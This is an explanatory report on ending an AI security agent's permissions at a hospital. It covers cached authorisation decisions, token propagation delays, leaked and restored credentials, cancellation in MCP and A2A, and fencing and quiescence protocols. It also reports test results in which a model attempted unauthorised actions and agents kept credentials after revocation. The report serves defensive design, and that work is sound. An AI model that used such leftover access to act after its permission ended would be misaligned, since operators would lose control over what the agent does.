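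The exact record always fitted within the memory limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's memories contained enough information to pass a set of automatic checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. These tests were artificial and covered few models, and they don't show how often an agent would make such mistakes in real use.

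A separate test ran Qwen through two sets of 128 episodes. In the first set, the model's decisions took effect directly, while in the second, a program checked each attempt against a trusted record of grants. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each set. All eight went through without the check, and the program blocked all eight with it. The protection came entirely from the check, since the model's judgement was no better in the second set. The hospital's identity server should therefore keep the grant records and decide who still has access, even if an agent proposes which grants to revoke.

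## Cached permissions and stored credentials

The hospital's identity server can have an exact record of every grant, but the record ends a permission only where somebody consults it. Services and agents keep copies of earlier answers so that they don't have to ask again. When the operator withdraws the defensive agent's emergency rights at five o'clock, a firewall may still have its earlier decision to admit the agent. The agent may have a token in a file, and its notes may contain what it read while it had access. Revocation, expiry and brokers affect these leftovers differently:

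| What remains | Revocation | Expiry | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier's saved decision | Ends it only if the verifier discards the decision | Ends it only if the decision lapses with the token | The operator's switch stops requests before they reach the verifier |
| The agent's copy of a credential | Makes it useless at verifiers that learn of the revocation | Makes it useless at verifiers that check the time | The agent never receives the credential |
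| Information the agent has read | No effect | No effect | No effect on what the agent already has |

### Why verifiers save decisions

Verifiers save decisions, as they do introspection answers, to avoid a lookup at every request. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes how Google does this for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The Zanzibar system stores and checks permissions for these services, and in 2019 it was answering more than 10 million requests a second. A single search can require hundreds of checks, and one check may have to follow a long chain of nested groups. Many checks involve the same few popular groups, which can overload the database servers.

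Zanzibar therefore saves both final and intermediate answers to permission checks. A saved answer is available for only about 10% of the checks that one server passes to another, but Pang and colleagues report that even low rates like this keep 500,000 internal requests a second from piling up on busy servers.

If the hospital's firewall caches an "allow" decision at 04:58 and keeps it for five minutes, the defensive agent can still unblock an address at 05:02, after the operator has revoked its rights. This can happen even when the identity server's record is correct and the network is working.

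### The "new enemy" problem

Old decisions do the most harm when somebody relies on a revocation that has just happened. Suppose the operator removes the agent from the access list of the incident notes at 05:00, then asks a colleague to add the new backup passwords. If a server checks the agent's next request against the list as it stood at 04:59, the agent can read passwords that nobody had written down until after it lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. (The older notes matter less, because the agent could have copied them before five.)

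The problem can also involve two access lists. Documents moved into a folder inherit the folder's list. If the operator removes the agent from that list and her colleague then moves documents into the folder, a server that applies the move without the removal will show the documents to the agent.

Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens called zookies. When the colleague saves the passwords, the document service asks Zanzibar whether she may edit the notes. Zanzibar checks the latest lists and returns a zookie, which encodes the current time, and the service stores it with the new text. The service sends the zookie along with every later check on that text, and Zanzibar must then use a snapshot of the lists at least as recent as the zookie. If $T_r$ is the time of the removal, $T_c$ the time in the zookie and $T_s$ the time of the snapshot, then

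$$T_r < T_c \le T_s$$

Every snapshot that Zanzibar may use therefore includes the removal. This depends on Google's Spanner database, whose timestamps follow the true order of events across data centres. Saved answers don't break the rule, because Zanzibar stores each one under its snapshot time and reuses it only for checks at that time. It rounds these times up, for example to the next multiple of one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share an answer.

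A zookie guarantees that permission checks respect the order of events, but it doesn't ensure that a revoked permission stops working quickly. If nobody has edited a document since March, its zookie lets Zanzibar check permissions against any snapshot since March. Zanzibar normally chooses a recent one, but the agent might still be able to read the document briefly after its access is removed at five o'clock. The removal also produces a zookie, and a service that sent it with each check would refuse the agent immediately. But every service would need to receive that zookie, and delivering it is as hard as notifying every verifier of the revocation.

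Zanzibar is stricter about edits, which it always checks against the latest lists. The hospital could separate its agents' reads from their edits in the same way. A firewall might use a slightly old decision when an agent reads its rules, but check the agent's rights again before letting it change one. Smaller organisations can get similar guarantees from SpiceDB, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar. It uses ZedTokens, AuthZed's equivalent of zookies.

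### How long a change takes to spread

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* states that a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to spread, but can take seven or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes, but can take hours. An agent making four calls a second could make 480 calls in the two minutes after an administrator revokes its role, or 1,680 in seven minutes.

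Removing a member from a group is generally slower than adding one, so an agent may gain a role through a group faster than it loses it. The hospital should therefore give the emergency role directly to the defensive agent instead of adding it to an administrator group. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* also warns that changes take time to become visible everywhere and tells customers to design their applications to account for the delay.

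Pang and colleagues report that Google's cloud permissions run on Zanzibar, a consistent store of permissions. Evidently, such a store doesn't guarantee that customers' revocations take effect quickly.

### A five-minute cache behind a one-minute token

Suppose the identity server issues one-minute tokens to the defensive agent, and each firewall saves its decisions for five minutes. The operator ends the emergency rights at 05:00. How long the agent can continue depends on what the firewall checks before it uses a saved decision:

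| What the firewall does | Longest exposure | Calls at four a second |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the decision but checks the token's expiry at every request | 1 minute | 240 |
| Saves the decision and skips the expiry check | 6 minutes | 1,440 |
| Checks a fresh identity token at every request but saves the agent's rights | 5 minutes | 1,200 |

In the first case, the server issued the last token just before 05:00, so the agent loses access by 05:01 and the cache makes no difference. In the second, the agent might first present that token just before 05:01. The firewall would then validate it, cache the "allow" result and keep accepting the token until almost 05:06.

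The third case arises when tokens prove only who the agent is and the firewall looks up the agent's rights elsewhere. The agent still needs to prove its identity to read logs, so the server keeps renewing its tokens after 05:00. If the firewall last looked up the agent's rights just before 05:00, it will use the cached answer until almost 05:05, even if each token lasts only ten seconds.

The cache therefore lengthens the exposure window when a saved decision can outlast the token, or when the right isn't in the token. The firewall can prevent the first problem by giving each decision an expiry time. For a decision made at time $t$ with a cache lifetime of $C$, this is

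$$e_{decision} = \min(t + C,\; e_{token})$$

Some caches restart the five-minute timer whenever somebody uses an entry. If the firewall also skipped the expiry check, an agent that called four times a second could keep its access for as long as it kept calling. Delays from several layers of caching can add up. If the firewall caches answers from a policy server that itself gives answers up to five minutes old, the delay in the third case can reach ten minutes.

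The identity server can also send the firewalls a message to discard the agent's saved decisions, but each firewall has to be able to find them. If a firewall stores decisions under the text of each token, a message that names only the agent doesn't identify which ones to delete.

An approval from the start of a session is also a saved decision. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that decided an agent's authorization once, at the start, with one that rechecked it before each sensitive operation. In 112 cases, the authorization became invalid or the system could no longer confirm it. The first system rejected none of the final operations in those cases, and the second rejected all of them.

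These totals follow from the design, since the fixed version couldn't detect changes. Only 16 of the cases involved revocation. The others included expiry, a narrower scope and an authorization service that didn't respond. All 16 tasks with valid authorization succeeded, so rechecking didn't stop legitimate work in these tests. But Ma and colleagues ran scripted operations on local systems, so they didn't measure the delay from checking with a distant server before every action.

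### Credentials in files, logs and memory

Besides the configuration files and logs that NIST mentions, Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* lists software containers and memory dumps among the places where credentials end up. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searches public code on GitHub for them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens there in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code changes grew by 43%, so leaks per change fell slightly.

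GitGuardian found 24,008 different leaked secrets in configuration files for MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, and 2,117 of them were confirmed as valid. Popular setup guides had told developers to put keys in these files. Of the code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 3.2% contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The agent may not have caused the difference, because developers still choose what to publish.

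About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian examined began outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste credentials while trying to fix something urgently. The hospital's operator might do the same by pasting the backup key into her conversation with the defensive agent. The agent's software would then probably resend the key to the model at every step and might keep it in a log of the conversation. If the agent also saved the key in its long-term memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, it could find and use the key weeks later.

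Okta's Kirk and Daly tested agents in 2026 and concluded in *Phishing the agent* that agents can't always be trusted to hold the credentials people give them.

Searching for every copy is rarely practical. When attackers published data from 6,943 compromised machines, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places each. Cancelling the backup key at its issuer makes every copy useless at once, including any in the agent's memory. Expiry also makes every copy useless, even if nobody knows about the leak. Many organisations apparently neither cancel leaked secrets nor let them expire, since more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

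### Tokens bound to a key

A copied token is useless to a thief if each request also needs a signature that only the agent can make. The agent creates a key pair, with private key $sk$ and public key $pk$, and the issuer puts the hash $H(pk)$ in the token. For each request, the agent sends $pk$ and the signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; a \,\|\, t \,\|\, c \,\|\, H(\text{token}))$$

Here $a$ is the service's address and the request type, $t$ is the time, and $c$ is a random value that the verifier can supply. The verifier checks that $pk$ matches the hash in the token and that the signature is valid. DPoP, an OAuth standard, works roughly this way.

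If the private key is stored in a file beside the token, anyone who copies the folder gets both. The defensive agent's machine can instead keep the key in a security chip that signs messages but never releases the key. If the agent then accidentally writes the token to a log, someone who reads the log can't use the token to gain access.

Binding stops other people from using the token, but the defensive agent can still sign requests with it after five o'clock. The operator therefore has to revoke the token or wait for it to expire. As with heartbeat keys, an intruder who controls the machine may be able to use the chip, and signatures made in advance are a risk unless the verifier supplies a new $c$ each time.

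The protection also depends on every verifier checking the signature. An old backup server that checks only the token would accept a copy from anyone. Binding does not protect ordinary API keys or download links that work for anyone who has them.

### Restored and copied agents

Operators save snapshots of long-running agents so that they can recover from a crash without starting again. A snapshot may contain an agent's files, conversation, memory and credentials. Suppose the hospital saves a snapshot of the defensive agent at 04:30, the operator ends the emergency at 05:00, and the agent crashes at 05:30. The restored agent has its emergency token again. It may also have a single-use approval to delete a damaged backup, even though it already used that approval at 04:45.

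Whether withdrawn permissions and used approvals work again after the snapshot is restored depends on where their withdrawal or use was recorded. If the identity server has the record, it can still refuse them. But if the agent's own software keeps the list, restoring the snapshot erases every entry added since 04:30. *ACRFence* (2026) calls this kind of failure authority resurrection and requires that a credential used up before a restore stay used up afterwards.

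*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, warns that restoring an agent can re-grant a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide a way to roll an agent back. It argues that researchers treat rollback as a useful feature and rarely ask whether the restored agent should still have its old permissions.

Copying an agent from a snapshot can also restore permissions that are no longer valid. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, compares the permissions in the snapshot with the current ones before it starts the copy. It removes any that have been revoked, have expired or have a limited number of uses. This works for permissions that the system manages, but a bearer token that the agent has saved in a text note would presumably be copied unnoticed.

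*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, from October 2026, proposes a more general safeguard. It concerns agents that rewrite their own code, so replacing, copying and restoring them is routine. Its central ledger treats each new version as a separate generation, even if the code is identical to an earlier one. In simplified form, a generation's identifier is

$$id = H(n \,\|\, p \,\|\, A \,\|\, m)$$

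where $n$ is a number the ledger has never used before, $p$ is the parent generation, $A$ is the list of ancestors, and $m$ is a hash of the agent's code and settings. Suppose the defensive agent was generation 7 when it received its emergency rights. After the crash, the hospital registers the restored agent as generation 8. Its $m$ is the same but its $n$ is new, so its identifier differs and the old grant doesn't apply to it. Any rights it gets need a new decision.

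The ledger also records what earlier generations used. In one test, a generation had used 90 of its 100 units before its replacement took over, so the replacement could use only the remaining 10. Copies of an agent have to divide the remaining budget between them. Without this rule, two copies of an agent with a budget of 100 could use 200 in total.

The ledger gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases, compared with 23 for a simplified version of cascading revocation and 29 for a rule that checked each generation separately. The paper's two researchers chose the cases and wrote both simplified alternatives themselves, so the scores show which failures the ledger can prevent but not how often those failures occur.

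The ledger controls only the actions that pass through it, so a restored agent that still has an ordinary API key can use that key without approval. The prototype also doesn't test whether a caller has the right key. If somebody started an unregistered copy of generation 7 while the original was still running, both would present the same identifier, and the ledger alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. Requiring a signature from a key held in the original machine's security chip could distinguish them, because a copy on another machine couldn't sign with that key.

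### What the agent still knows

After the emergency, patient records, staff phone numbers and a list of unpatched servers may remain in the defensive agent's conversation and memory, its sub-agents' notes and its reports to the operator.

Deleting the text may not be enough either. A server that runs a language model often keeps intermediate results from earlier text, called KV state, to avoid processing the text again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on seven families of models in which leftover KV state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. In the experiment, the agent had abandoned a line of work, and its request no longer contained the deleted text. According to the paper, this should happen mainly when the server keeps the state after the agent abandons the work, so the hospital should end the whole session as well as delete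 the text.

Some of the information can at least be made useless. If the agent read the backup passwords, the operator can change them, and if it learned which servers lacked patches, her colleagues can install the patches. Patient records can't be made useless this way, so the hospital has to limit what the agent sees of them beforehand. For instance, a broker could leave patients' names out of its replies, because the agent doesn't need them to find an intruder.

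The hospital could also run the emergency work in a separate session with its own memory. At five o'clock the operator would end that session, and the agent would go back to reading logs with the memory it had before two o'clock. That memory wouldn't include how the intruder got in, which the agent might need the following night, so a person could write it a short account of the attack without patient data or passwords. The full logs would go into an archive open to the reviewers but not to the agent.

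## Work already under way when a permission ends

At five o'clock the operator revokes the defensive agent's token and stops its process, but other services already have some of the agent's work. The directory is scheduled to run a batch of account lockouts at seven. A queue holds messages for a program that restores servers, and an outside supplier is preparing a backup. These services accepted the work while the agent still had its permissions. They can finish it without the agent, and many will never check its token again.

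### Where the token no longer matters

A service often checks a permission when it accepts a job and then does the job with its own credentials. The table lists common kinds of leftover work:

| Leftover work | Why revoking the token may miss it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Message in a queue | The queue checked the token on arrival, and the program that reads the message has its own credentials | The program checks the grant before it acts |
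| Scheduled job | The scheduler runs it under a service account | Someone deletes the schedule and stops any run that has started |
| Callback from an outside service | The service sends it with its own key when its work finishes | The hospital's receiving program refuses callbacks that belong to an ended grant |
| Reservation with a supplier | The supplier may not ask for the token again when it confirms | The supplier checks the grant before confirming, or the reservation expires |
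| Half-finished transaction | The database checked the token when it prepared the change and may not check it when it completes the change | The database checks the grant before completing the change |

If a schedule adds a message to the queue every hour, the operator has to remove the schedule as well as the messages already queued. A queue may also redeliver a message after the program reading it crashes, so old work can resurface long after the operator thought it had finished.

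### What a cancel request promises

The operator could ask each service to cancel the agent's work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, has a request for this. When an agent calls a tool, the server can reply with the identifier of a long-running task, and the agent can use the identifier to check progress or request cancellation. *Tasks*, a draft MCP extension, requires the server to acknowledge the cancellation request but not to stop the work. The task's status may still be "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. The operator therefore needs to keep checking the status after the server acknowledges the request.

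Under an earlier version, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), the server had to mark a task "cancelled" before replying to a cancellation request, and the task kept that status even if the work ran to completion. An operator could have seen "cancelled" next to a batch of lockouts that had all taken effect. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* explains that the newer reply is only an acknowledgement because, in many systems, a separate worker controls whether and when the work stops, so the server often can't determine the outcome when it replies.

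The redesign also removed the request that listed a client's tasks, because servers often couldn't tell which tasks belonged to which client. If the operator stops the agent and nobody has saved its task identifiers, she can't use MCP to find out what is still running. Servers also have to check the caller's permission on every task request, so an agent can't cancel its own tasks after she revokes its token. If the agent isn't compromised, it is better to request the cancellations before revoking the token. If it is compromised, she should revoke the token immediately, and she then needs her own way to cancel tasks at each server.

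A tool call over HTTP that doesn't create a task has no identifier the client can use to cancel it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), closing the response stream counts as cancellation, and a client should do this when a call takes too long. Closing the stream leaves it unclear whether the tool had already made the change.

A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets agents assign tasks to each other, offers a similarly weak guarantee. Zhu and Wang describe its cancel request as an attempt that may not stop the underlying work. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* lists "cancelled" as a final state, along with completed, rejected and failed. If an agent has already finished, the command in Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* returns the task's existing final state. A copy of the specification from General Intelligence Systems also defines an error for tasks in a state that doesn't allow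 cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for A2A cancellation, says clients should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports this. An operator who receives no more updates therefore can't tell whether the work stopped.

Other software has the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Cancel a Task* calls cancellation "best-effort" and warns that the operation may still be terminating when the reply arrives. A stronger promise would be hard to keep, because a supplier that has overwritten half a disk can't stop there and leave the server usable. Zhu and Wang accept that cancellation has to be cooperative for work that may already have passed a point of no return, and object only to treating an acknowledgement as proof that the work has ended.

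### A write that arrives after its lease

Late work can also cause trouble when everyone follows the rules of a lease. Suppose two restore agents, A and B, take turns writing to the pharmacy's database, and each needs a five-minute lease to do so:

1. At 03:00, A gets the lease.
2. At 03:04, A confirms that its lease is still valid and prepares a write. Its machine then freezes.
3. At 03:05, A's lease expires. B gets the next lease and, at 03:06, writes newer prescriptions.
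4. At 03:07, A's machine recovers, and A sends the write it had prepared.

If the database accepts A's write, old prescriptions replace new ones. A can't prevent this by checking its lease more often, because its machine could always freeze just after the last check. A slow network could also delay the write. The database could compare the lease's expiry time with its own clock, but it would still accept the write if that clock were three minutes slow.

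The usual remedy is to number the leases in rising order and have the database check the numbers. Each write carries the number of its lease, and the database remembers the highest number it has accepted. If A's lease is number 41 and B's is number 42, the database handles their writes like this:

| Write arrives | Lease number | Highest accepted so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:01, from A | 41 | 40 | Accept |
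| 03:06, from B | 42 | 41 | Accept |
| 03:07, from A | 41 | 42 | Refuse |

In 2006 Mike Burrows described this method in a paper on Chubby, Google's lock service. A program that holds a Chubby lock can get a "sequencer" and pass it to the servers it uses. The sequencer includes a number that rises each time the lock changes hands. For servers that couldn't check sequencers, Chubby could instead make the next program wait up to a minute for the lock after its holder failed. A write delayed for longer than that would still get through. Martin Kleppmann, who helped popularise the method in a 2016 article, calls the number a fencing token.

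The database has to compare the number and save the data in one indivisible step, or it will have the same gap between checking and acting that Murϕ found in forwarders. It also has to keep the highest number after a restart.

Numbered leases work well for handovers because the next holder's write raises the lowest number the database will accept. If the operator ends lease 42 and nobody takes over, no write raises that number, and the database would still accept a late write under lease 42. Somebody has to set the database to refuse every number below 43. This creates a fence, a check at the point where an operation would take effect that rejects it if its permission has ended.

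### One worker, two grants

A fence needs to distinguish work done under the ended grant from other work by the same program. Zhu and Wang show why with a worker that serves two roots, their term for independent sources of permission. In the hospital's case, the worker could be a restore program at the backup supplier, with the operator's emergency grant and the pharmacy's own permission as its two roots.

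Before five o'clock, the defensive agent reserves a restore with the supplier and puts a message about it in the worker's queue. After the operator revokes the token, the worker can still use the reservation and the message to overwrite a server.

If the worker carries on, it may complete the emergency restore because it still has the pharmacy's permission, although the pharmacy never approved that restore. Zhu and Wang call this laundering authority. Shutting down the worker would prevent it, but would also stop the pharmacy's restores. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets the worker finish a job under another root only after a new authorization decision for exactly the same operation, and the system records the change of root in a receipt. If the job needed both roots from the start, the worker can't continue with only one.

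The protocol aims for a state Zhu and Wang call root-scoped quiescence. In this state, no registered service will accept a new change under the ended grant. There is also a record of everything the services had accepted but not finished when the grant ended, or accepted before their fences were in place.

### The cut and the fences

The issuer gives each root a number, which works like a lease number. Suppose the emergency grant has number 7. To end it, the issuer makes a "cut", a single transaction that retires number 7 and finalizes two lists. One list contains every service that could act under the grant, and the other contains every message sent between services under it. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or enlarge any permission under number 7.

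The cut doesn't affect work that other services have already accepted. Each service has to learn about the cut and install its own fence, which might happen as follows:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00:00 | The issuer makes the cut | Nobody can get new permissions under number 7 |
| 05:00:02 | The firewalls install their fences | They refuse changes under number 7 |
| 05:00:40 | The supplier accepts a restore under number 7 | The restore goes ahead, but the supplier has to account for it |
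| 05:01:10 | The supplier installs its fence | It issues a receipt for the 05:00:40 restore |
| 05:02:00 | A delayed message under number 7 reaches the supplier | The supplier refuses it |

The supplier only has to know whether it accepted a change before or after it installed its own fence, so it doesn't need to compare its clock with the issuer's. But it can't install the fence until it learns of the revocation, so a lost connection delays the fence just as it delays any other revocation.

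### Accounting for messages in transit

The supplier and the hospital's queue could both correctly report no unfinished work while a message is travelling between them. Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s when they tried to determine whether a computation spread over many machines had finished. Zhu and Wang draw on that research, but their question is different because a program may still be busy with the pharmacy's work after the emergency grant has ended, and a scheduled job can still start when every program is idle.

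Their protocol gives each message a unique identifier. Let $T$ be the identifiers on the list that the issuer fixed at the cut, $S$ those that the senders report, and $A$ those for which a receiver has recorded a final outcome. The accounts balance only if

$$S = T = A$$

and each identifier appears exactly once. A final outcome means that the receiver accepted the message into a job that it also accounts for, refused it at a fence, or let it expire under an enforced deadline.

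Comparing message counts would not be enough. Suppose the queue sends messages 1, 2 and 3, and the supplier records outcomes for 1, 2 and 2. Both counts are three, but message 3 has no recorded outcome.

For this accounting, the issuer needs a complete list of the messages that other organisations' systems have sent each other, and probably few suppliers keep such records in a form they could share. The issuer also needs a complete list of services. If the defensive agent left a script on a server that isn't on the list, the protocol doesn't cover that script.

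### Three verdicts

A verifier then combines the reports and gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has its fence, and all work and messages under the grant are accounted for | The supplier has refused the last delayed message |
| Not quiescent | At least one specific piece of work can still take effect, or a fence let something through | A restore is still waiting in the queue |
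| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | A clinic's firewall hasn't replied |

If the verifier knows of a waiting restore and also can't reach the clinic, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the waiting restore alone rules out quiescence. A verdict never improves just because time passes. If the clinic's firewall never comes back, the verdict stays indeterminate, and the operator has to isolate the firewall or accept the risk. Reporting only success or failure wouldn't tell the operator whether she is dealing with a waiting restore or an unreachable firewall, which she has to handle differently.

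After the verifier declares a grant "quiescent", a service may still complete a change that it accepted before its fence was in place, provided it has issued a receipt for the change. For example, if the directory checks the seven o'clock lockouts only when it accepts them, the verifier could declare the grant quiescent at 5:02 and the staff would still lose their accounts at seven. The fence would stop the lockouts if the directory checked them again when it ran the job. The operator should therefore read the receipts as well as the verdict, and delete any accepted job she doesn't want.

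### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate process scheduled a change, acknowledged a cancel request and then attempted the change anyway. Only the measures taken after scheduling differed:

| Measures taken | Cases | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a cut at the issuer | 1 | Accepted |
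| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The comparison shows that the fence caused the refusals. The fence also held after the system restarted, and when a process that had loaded the records before the cut attempted a change afterwards. The system made that process reload the current records before deciding on the change. Other cases covered missing fences, messages in transit and the switch from one root to another.

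All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that they had falsified. They had recalculated the hashes after each change, so the checker had to find inconsistencies in the events rather than hash mismatches.

These results show that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang chose the cases, defined the correct outcomes and wrote both programs. The changes were harmless entries in a local file, and no outside service took part. MCP and A2A appear in the tests only as labels for types of service. The tests therefore don't show whether a real supplier could install a fence within a minute, or would agree to supply the receipts. The broader safety claim rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes complete lists, honest records and a fence at every service where a change can take effect.

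### Services that nobody can certify

Some services accept a request and reveal nothing more about it. Suppose the hospital uses an outside paging company that replies "accepted" to each message but sends no receipt when it has finished with one. Customers can't query pending messages, block messages sent under a grant that has ended, or set an expiry time that the company enforces.

At five o'clock the company might have nothing left to send, or it might have one delayed page that will call the night staff to the wrong building at six. The operator sees the same thing in both cases, so any method based on what she sees must give the same result. A method that reports "quiescent" could be wrong about the delayed page, and one that never reports it can't confirm that the work has ended even when it has. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid this choice, and their protocol reports "indeterminate".

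An MCP server that only acknowledges cancellation leaves the operator in much the same position. Analysis can't supply the missing evidence, so the hospital has to ask for it before signing a contract. An enforced expiry time may be the easiest to get from the paging company. If the company deleted every unsent page after 15 minutes, the operator would know by 5:15 that no page submitted before five was still waiting. The hospital should insist on a fence and receipts from any supplier that can overwrite servers, because a late restore could do far more damage in those 15 minutes than a late page.

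### Stopping the next change and reversing the last one

A fence doesn't undo earlier changes, so it can leave a task half finished, as can a grant that expires too soon. Suppose the defensive agent has taken the pharmacy's system offline and replaced its database, and only has to reconnect the system. If the fence blocks that last step, the pharmacy can't fill prescriptions, even though every part of the revocation has worked.

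Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to prepare for such interruptions in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a long transaction into steps $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and give each step a compensating step $C_i$ that undoes its effect. If the work stops after step $j$, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \ldots,\, T_j,\, C_j,\, \ldots,\, C_2,\, C_1$$

For the pharmacy, the system would restore the saved copy of the old database and then reconnect it. Zhu and Wang cite this work to show that compensation is a separate task that somebody has to design and authorise. The fence would also reject the compensating steps if they carried the number of the ended grant, so the operator needs to issue a new, narrow grant for them. If she suspects that the intruder controls the defensive agent, she should give that grant to someone else.

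Repairs should wait until the fence is in place. If the operator unlocks a doctor's account at 05:05 and a delayed lockout reaches the directory at 05:10, the doctor loses access again. The operator also has to know which of the agent's requests succeeded. If the agent requested a new copy of the database, never received a reply, and the request had failed, restoring the saved copy would erase every prescription entered since the agent made that copy. Zhu and Wang mention *AID-Guard*, a design that requires requests sent before the revocation to be reconciled with the service rather than presumed cancelled.

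Some effects have no compensating step. If the hospital pages staff to the wrong building, it can send a correction, but it can't give them back the time they spent there. Delaying the last step helps when an effect would be permanent. When an agent deletes a backup, for example, the backup system could hide it immediately and erase it 24 hours later. The operator could recover the backup during that day. If the system also checked the fence just before erasing, it would keep any backup whose deletion was authorised by a grant that had since ended.
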